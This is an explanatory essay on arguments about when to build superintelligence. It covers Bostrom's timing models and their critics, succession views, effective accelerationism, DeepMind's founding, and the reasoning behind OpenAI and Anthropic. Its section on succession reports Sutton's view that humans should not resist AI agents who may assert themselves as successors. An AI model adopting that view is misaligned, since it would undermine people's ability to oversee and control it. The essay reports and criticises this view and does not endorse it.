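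Nick Bostrom has written the best-known papers on both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observes that stars are burning with nobody to use their light. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

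The paper grants that this looks like an overwhelming case for speed, but concludes that a utilitarian who counts all future people equally should minimise existential risk and hardly worry about timing. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, 1 percent of it is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

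On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. When only people now alive were counted, the required reduction was 0.6 percentage points, six million times as much. The difference comes entirely from who is counted, and no disagreement about the technology produces one as large.

The ten million years express how much the future is worth. Nobody could plan to wait that long, because humanity would have to survive until then. If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1 percent a year, someone who counts all future generations should also launch superintelligence eventually, once another year of work would reduce the risk of launching by less than about 0.08 percentage points. That person would still accept a much longer delay than someone who counts only the living.

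The last part of Bostrom's 2003 paper, which is quoted less often, considers a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because it harms people who exist or will exist anyway, not because it prevents other happy people from existing. Someone who holds this view, and who thinks people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom concluded that this person should put more emphasis on speed.

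*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a growth economics paper, extends an older model in which the chance of dying is enough to make even people who are not impatient discount the future at a steady rate. The risk of human extinction has the same effect. The paradox is that acknowledging this risk makes the future count for less, which weakens the incentive to protect it.

### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

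Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

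(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

The next version allows for waiting. The risk P shrinks by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Rearranged, the condition for waiting is that the yearly fall in P exceeds

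m₀(1 − P) − m₁

This is the earlier rule with one more term, which gives credit for the years people live while they wait. The paper's recommended delays include these:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
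| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching now is often better because waiting achieves little. When it is very fast, a short wait is better because the work is soon done. Long delays are favoured when progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast safety progress will be.

The model's death rate is also too high in the early years. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, because a constant rate of 1 in 40 produces an average of 40 remaining years. But only about 0.75 percent of people die in a year. Real death rates start low and climb as people age, so the model overstates early deaths and makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent in the same formula lengthens the recommended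 wait from eight months to more than eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it gets older, but the true answer is probably much closer to eleven years than to eight months.

Other assumptions can change the answer just as much. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once. If people are also reluctant to gamble the years they have for many more, the best wait is 4.4 years. Bostrom says that these refinements leave the basic pattern intact, which is true for low risks and fast progress.

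### Fast at first, slow at the end

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that a pause adds the most safety just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their research. In the main version of his model, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

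For many starting levels of risk, the best pause in the model lasts between a few months and a little over a year. These lengths come almost directly from the assumed schedule of safety progress. The two fast phases together last 1.3 years and cut the risk roughly in half, and 1.3 years is the most common pause in the results. In more than half of the cases in the main table, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. The model shows that people should wait for an early burst of safety progress and then end the pause, but it assumes that the burst will happen. It also assumes that people can keep a finished AGI under control while they study it, which Vinge thought impossible.

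If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying would often be the best choice in the model. For example, if AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone deciding whether to do capabilities research, and also the one that depends most on the burst.

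The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year. Under the simple rule, with p at 20 percent, a year's delay is in that person's interest if it lowers the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points. For someone with an illness that kills half its patients within a year, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 40 percentage points. Bostrom adds that people with hard lives have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

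Bostrom does not think any of this settles policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to military programmes or less careful countries, chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also points out that the leaders are only a few months ahead, which would barely cover the first burst of safety work.

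### Replies to Bostrom

Most published criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests the paper counts and what it assumes those interests are. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that real people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He said the paper's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, and that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics. He did not claim that the view was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered.

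Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for decisions by a whole society. He argued that earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality if they had followed it. He also argued that governments do care about people who don't exist yet, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the living than on such plans, and often leave debts to later generations. Another reader cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

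Even a little concern for future generations changes the basic model's answer. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Every recommended launch moved back by at least four years. With a 20 percent risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. On the model's own assumptions, the longer wait cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The main weakness of the case for speed seems to be that it holds only if people care hardly at all about their descendants.

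Another reader cited a footnote that allows P to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model assigns equal value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and if they care at all about humanity continuing, the first is worse because it usually leaves no survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable.

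Several readers complained that the paper leaves out other ways to save lives, such as drugs against ageing or preserving people's brains until medicine improves. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. He also recommends longer pauses if the death rate collapses before the launch, but he never estimates how likely that is. Other readers pointed to outcomes worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else permanently at their mercy, and a model whose only bad outcome is extinction does not account for this.

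The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison to surgery makes the omission more awkward, since surgeons ask for consent before they operate. Häggström also found the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom had already written in his 2003 paper that speed matters more with that focus, and by 2023 he was saying publicly that never building AGI would be a tragedy, in an interview that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses. His conclusion for people alive today has stayed much the same, though he has changed which group of people he writes about.

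Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration and forget its assumptions, and this soon happened. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". A second line added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

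### Machines as heirs

All these calculations treat the end of humanity as a disaster, but a few AI researchers are less sure. On the succession view, machine minds could be worthy heirs to humanity, much as children are to their parents, and people should welcome them even if they take over.

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains himself, predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that artilects, short for "artificial intellects", would become the main issue in global politics during the 21st century. His later conference paper, *The Artilect War*, describes three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. Terrans want to stop them. Cyborgs hope to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their own brains. In a Vice interview, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said that Cosmists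 see building artilects as human destiny.

In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis predicted a war between Terrans and Cosmists. Terrans believe that artilects might one day exterminate humanity as a pest, so they would eventually be willing to kill the Cosmists first. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. About 200 million people were killed for political reasons in the 20th century, and de Garis thought this war would kill billions, because it would be fought with later weapons and over the survival of the species. Extropians were already discussing the idea in 1997. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) compared it with the views of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought the machines might move into space and leave the Earth alone for a time.

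The camps de Garis predicted have appeared decades before the war he expected between them, and they argue mainly about policy. But he wrongly assumed that people would build artilects because they valued them above humans. Most builders today say that superintelligence will be good for people. Bostrom's 2026 paper defends taking the risk for the sake of humans alone, so it uses the Terrans' priority to support the Cosmists' goal.

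Richard Sutton is a better example of a Cosmist. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and he works at an AGI company called Keen Technologies, according to Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of a podcast series on "worthy successors". In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued for succession in four steps:

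1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how things should go.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

These steps support a prediction, and Sutton thinks people should be glad if it comes true. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he said that humans are not the final or ultimate beings and should not resist the rise of AI. He warned against holding AI agents in an inferior position, because they might eventually assert themselves as successors anyway.

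The prediction that AI will succeed humans is open to doubt at its first step, because countries have restricted some weapons despite having no common government. Welcoming these successors also requires believing that they will be worth having, which greater intelligence does not guarantee. Few people would consider Yudkowsky's 1997 design a worthy successor, since its computers had no programs to run.

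Another objection is that humans may prefer their own kind without a theory to justify it. One reply, from the debate in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, is that if everyone may pursue their own desires regardless of larger principles, then so may the researchers who want to build powerful AI, and after them the AI. This reply works against people who rely on preference alone, but it has less force against those who think a majority may stop a minority from risking everyone's lives.

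Succession is a poor reason to hurry, even for someone who accepts it. If machine descendants matter as much as human ones, the argument of *Astronomical Waste* applies to them too. They have the same billions of years ahead of them, so a delay of decades would lose almost nothing compared with the gain from a slightly better chance of getting descendants worth having. A believer in succession has reason to rush only if other dangers are growing quickly or if delay would not affect what the machines are like.

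### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 and turned the case for building AI faster into a political cause. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then started an AI hardware company.

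The founders took their theory from physics. They held that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and free markets both help with this, and that people should speed the process up rather than try to steer it. They claimed no special loyalty to biological life, so their theory allows for machines to succeed it. The theory is weakest where it infers what people ought to do from how the universe tends to develop, since matter also tends towards disorder and nobody infers that people ought to promote disorder.

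The argument about lives has had more political use. In an October 2023 manifesto that named Beff Jezos among its patron saints, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a form of murder when people die because someone held back AI that could have saved them. Under the simple rule, this argument ignores the lives that a delay might save, unless the risk is tiny. Andreessen did think it was tiny; he had written a few months earlier that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error.

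Andreessen differs from Bostrom, who recommends speed in many cases even when the risk is high. Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since AI that improved medicine only gradually would also save lives. Many accelerationists doubt that an explosion will happen, so belief in one does less to explain why they want to build AI than why the founders of the frontier labs do.

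Accelerationists also fear what governments would do with the power to stop AI. Sutton reached the same fear independently. In a speech covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared calls to control AI with attempts to control people, including what they say. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because each of them gains. Such cooperation depends on people still having something to offer machines that can do everything better.

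## How the belief led to the founding and funding of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had expected superintelligence for years and was afraid of it. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the singularity. The founders met their first large investor, Peter Thiel, through a Singularity Institute conference. Google bought the company in 2014, and it is now the frontier lab Google DeepMind.

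Much of the story comes from what the participants told journalists years later. Blog posts from 2007 to 2010 confirm what Legg believed and that Thiel supported the institute, but the accounts of who introduced whom, and what they said, rely on the participants' memories.

### How Shane Legg came to expect superintelligence

In 2000 Legg, a software engineer from New Zealand, was working at Ben Goertzel's AI company when Yudkowsky gave a talk there. The talk led Legg to start taking superintelligence seriously. He first heard the idea from Yudkowsky, who at the time still favoured building a superintelligence as fast as possible.

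In a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg also described the influence of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said that he first predicted human-level AI by about 2028 after reading it, and that the prediction led him to return to university. Both accounts are recollections, and they don't conflict. Kurzweil may have given him the date, and Yudkowsky the interest in what would happen after human-level AI arrived.

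Legg began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It gives every possible agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

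The definition does not refer to humans, so the human level has no special place on the scale. It also does not restrict what the rewards are for, so a machine could score very highly while pursuing a goal nobody would want. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave Legg a $10,000 prize.

Legg's forecast is on record from before DeepMind existed. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036. That October, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. It was Halloween, and the last of his 43 slides described a "Halloween scenario" for the early 2020s. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, wrote it up two days later:

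1. Desktop computers will run at a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second.
2. Researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network.
3. Scientists will understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.
4. Many groups will therefore be working on AGI with a brain-like design, and some will get promising results.
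5. Those groups will gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines, and an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent.
6. Nobody will have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

Legg's hardware forecast was good. A supercomputer first officially reached an exaflop in 2022, and by then the best graphics cards could reach about a petaflop on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Legg was also right that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. But the leading systems of the early 2020s learned mainly from text and owed little to new discoveries about the brain, and none suddenly became superintelligent.

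Wood considered two responses to the scenario. Moving the world's researchers to Friendly AI seemed very hard because they worked independently in many countries, and simply hoping that AGI would take longer seemed reckless.

### "Funding safe AGI"

Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute's approach in a 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI". His impression was that the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", would almost certainly fail.

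He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress and take on new ones. General safety work would continue in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan is appealing because backing more teams raises the chance that at least one reaches AGI. If each team has an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds is 40 percent. But if the safety work fails, backing ten teams also makes an unsafe AGI about eight times as likely as backing one. The plan therefore depends on its last step, in which the parent organisation has to notice serious progress in time and the leading team has to finish the safety work before anyone builds the AGI without it.

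Legg thought that most safety work would have to come late, a point he had made to Yudkowsky in 2008. In a 2011 interview he added that any abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. Bostrom's later advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause relies on a similar idea. Legg's own Halloween scenario is a good reason to doubt that idea, because in it hardly any time passes between a promising result and a superintelligence.

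By 2011 Legg was less sure that the jump would be sudden. He expected the people who understood a human-level machine to scale it up well past that level themselves, after which it would probably start to improve itself. He said this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible". Legg could therefore start an AGI company without being confident of an intelligence explosion, because he thought that AGI was probably coming within a couple of decades and that it mattered more than anything else.

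Legg also named AI as his number one risk for the century. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. Under the simple rule for weighing delay, a 5% risk could justify launching at once, while a 50% risk would usually favour waiting. Legg also worried that companies or governments might start an arms race once they began to take AGI seriously.

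DeepMind was one of the teams competing to build AGI, not the organisation that Legg's post had proposed. The part of his plan that survived was the idea of working on safety inside such a team, and Legg went on to lead the company's technical safety work on AGI.

### Hassabis's own reasons

Hassabis came to AI through games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and as a teenager he wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a hugely successful video game. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, traces Hassabis's interest in machine learning to watching himself improve at chess. On a trip to Japan in 1997, he told a board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. He started a games studio the next year, closed it in 2005 and then studied memory and imagination for a doctorate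 in neuroscience at University College London. According to an old friend, Charles Matthews, these steps were part of a plan Hassabis had made by the age of 20.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, also presents him as set on building AI before he knew the singularitarians. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's verdict that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". According to the review, Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, the journalist Tom Knowles (2026) quotes a grander phrase about Hassabis's hope for a machine that takes the place in the cosmos "once ascribed to an all-powerful divinity".

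There are two reasons for caution here. First, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, the biography draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, so it partly reflects how he sees himself. Second, Hassabis shared one important assumption with the singularitarians, that the safest way to build powerful AI was for a single group to do it. He imagined elite scientists working on it together at a secluded research centre. He later used their vocabulary too, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

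Hassabis would probably have tried to build AI even if the Singularity Institute had not existed. It is less clear whether Legg would have, though Kurzweil's book might have been enough to persuade him. The two met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg had a research post. Suleyman, a political activist, was a childhood friend of Hassabis.

### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005. The next year, the institute held the first Singularity Summit in partnership with Stanford University and with funding from Thiel. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 fundraising challenge, with Thiel backing the matching funds. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000.

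Thiel's reasons differed from the institute's. At the 2009 Summit, Hodson reports, Thiel said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. He could still give to the institute for that reason, since it planned to build a safe self-improving AI. He also liked long bets. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where he offered to match donations to eight unusual groups, including the institute and one that wanted to build cities at sea.

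Other people who took the risk seriously were less impressed by the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that he would attend that year's Summit. But he did not think giving to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. In the comments, a reader asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk caused the end of life instead. This was in August 2010, the same month Hassabis went to the Summit to look for money.

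### The meeting in August 2010

More than 600 people attended the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, where Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He said that some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, but that the brain was too subtle for this. Others had tried to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He wanted to learn from the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed DeepMind's logo, which was the company's first public appearance.

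According to Hodson, the talk was mainly an excuse to get a minute with Thiel, and Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited. Hassabis said in a *New York Times* interview, which Business Insider repeats, that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to hear about the company.

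According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel. This account gives more credit to the institute's circle, and less to Hassabis, than the chess story does. Both can be true, and both depend on what people remembered long afterwards. The Summit probably mattered more than the introduction, since a speaker at a conference that Thiel paid for had a fair chance of meeting him anyway.

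Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the figure as £1.4 million, roughly the same amount, out of a total of £2 million. Mallaby said at CFR in 2026 that this was very little for half the company, but that Hassabis had no alternative because nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest in AI when a product was more than a decade away. If that is right, DeepMind might have started much later or much smaller without the Summit. Hassabis did have the idea of making games and spending the profits on research, but his previous studio had failed.

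### Tallinn and Musk

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he traces his concern to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009. Fortune (2020) reports instead that investing in DeepMind was what first alarmed him. Semafor's order is more convincing because DeepMind did not exist in March 2009.

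Tallinn was not one of the first investors. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent. He also sat on the board. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits him with giving the institute $1.6 million, including matching funds.

Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". If an AI company is going to raise money anyway, a worried investor can replace an indifferent one and gain some influence without making AI arrive any sooner. The reasoning fails when the company can't find other investors, because the worried investor's money then pays for work that it could not otherwise do. DeepMind seems to have been closer to this second case, at least at the beginning. By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan had failed, and he was no longer sure anyone should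 be building such systems.

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of their companies. According to Mallaby, Musk said SpaceX was the most important project in the world, since people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He bought a stake in DeepMind and told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. Tallinn was probably worried about AI before he invested, but much of Musk's interest seems to have come from talking to Hassabis.

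### Deep learning and the sale to Google

The belief also affected whom DeepMind hired. TIME reports that Legg used to ask job applicants how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be, to see whether the subject put them off. Many people found it "completely bonkers", he said. This screening probably gave the company an unusually committed staff at a time when most AI researchers avoided the subject.

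The most important technique behind DeepMind's early success, deep learning, came from someone who did not expect AGI soon. Geoffrey Hinton had done more than almost anyone to make deep learning work, and according to Legg, he thought Legg's forecast for AGI was "pretty crazy". In December 2013 DeepMind published a program that combined deep neural networks with reinforcement learning and learned to play seven Atari games using only the screen image and the score. It beat earlier programs on six of the games and a human expert on three. Its lead author, Volodymyr Mnih, had done his doctorate under Hinton in Toronto. Testing the program on a set of different games fits Legg's definition of intelligence as a score across many environments, but the choice may also reflect Hassabis's interest in games since childhood.

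The singularitarian investors were also less patient than one might expect. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, and according to the LessWrong review, he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby writes that Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was. Hodson's sources said that DeepMind still had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, but the LessWrong review describes growing money troubles. Perhaps the company could have continued for a while, but not at the size Hassabis wanted.

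By this time deep learning was useful to large companies, and several of them wanted to buy DeepMind. Musk may have helped alert Google by boasting about his stake to its co-founder Larry Page. Facebook offered more money than Google. Over dinner, Mark Zuckerberg told Hassabis how amazing AI was, so Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg thought those were amazing too, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see how much more AI mattered. Musk also tried to buy the company, but he didn't have the computers it needed.

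Google had the computers, and Page had long been interested in AI. His father had worked on neural networks in the 1960s. Google bought DeepMind for about £400 million in January 2014. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000 percent, which would have turned $2.25 million into about $115 million. DeepMind then spent more than any believer in an intelligence explosion had offered to provide. In 2017 its staff alone cost £200 million, a hundred times its first funding round, and it lost £282 million.

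The founders' beliefs had more influence on the terms of the sale. A source told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI DeepMind might create under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so its exact terms remain uncertain. Control of AGI was an unusual thing to negotiate over, since the technology did not exist, and the agreement makes little sense unless the founders expected to build it.

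Hassabis still hoped the best researchers would join a single effort. In 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. In Mallaby's account, which is sympathetic to Hassabis, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to help start a rival, OpenAI.

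## The argument that worried people should build AGI first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men announced OpenAI within seven months.

The email contains the core of an argument that turns fear of AGI into a reason to build it. With the unstated parts filled in, it goes like this:

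1. Somebody will build AGI, probably soon, whatever worried people do.
2. How well it turns out depends on who builds it and how.
3. Worried people would build it more carefully than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. They have a real chance of being first, or of changing how the others behave.
5. By joining in, they would not make the others much faster or more careless.
6. So worried people should build AGI.

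The argument appeals most to people who already fear AGI, because the more dangerous AGI looks, the more it seems to matter who builds it. Shane Legg's 2009 plan to fund several safety-minded AGI teams relied on similar premises.

Some arithmetic shows how much has to be true. Suppose that without the new lab, the chance that AGI ends in disaster is b. The new lab would run a lower risk, a, and has a chance w of being first. But its arrival adds x to the risk that the other labs run, because they hurry to keep up. Founding the lab makes the world safer if

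w(b − a) > (1 − w)x

Suppose the rivals' risk, b, is 20 percent, the new lab's risk, a, is 10 percent, and the new lab's chance of being first, w, is one in four. The new lab then lowers the overall risk as long as x, the amount it adds to its rivals' risk, is less than about 3.3 percentage points. If its chance of being first is only one in ten, the limit is about 1.1 points. If the lab teaches its rivals to be careful, x is negative, and the lab lowers the overall risk even if it is never first. Much of the dispute over the frontier labs is about whether x is positive or negative, and nobody has measured x.

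### What the founders said

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he asked for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Musk has said that Google's Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for minding whether machines replaced humans, and that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind.

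The public announcement in December 2015 was milder. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that it would be important to have a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander still could not work out what they had been thinking. He wrote that they could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, since they had probably started one with DeepMind by creating OpenAI. Part of the explanation is in Altman's email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought AI was coming anyway and wanted a different winner.

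At first OpenAI also wanted to spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolise it. This fits badly with a belief in a hard takeoff. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever has the most computers and the fewest scruples. Alexander made that objection within days of OpenAI's announcement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took it up in a January 2016 email to his co-founders, saying it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

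OpenAI's 2018 charter did more to address the race. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might leave no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough, and so far it has kept competing.

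Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left to start a company they considered more serious about safety. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dario Amodei gives his fullest account of the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he thought the chance of disaster depended on the choices builders make, rather than being fixed. A company that built carefully could publish safety techniques for others to copy and attract the best staff, which would push its competitors to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and claims that it could make the total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist, which would make x negative in the terms used above.

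Amodei adds that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models comes closer to Altman's email, describing the company as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful developers should be at the frontier. Amodei also still makes the argument about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

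His evidence for the Race to the Top comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it rests on his word, and he has a strong interest in believing it. He also concedes the main difficulty, which is that a leading company can do more to improve the others' practices, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic now sells some of the strongest models in the world, though at first it tried to limit this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back for safety research until the gap with public models had narrowed.

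The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz thinks, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence.

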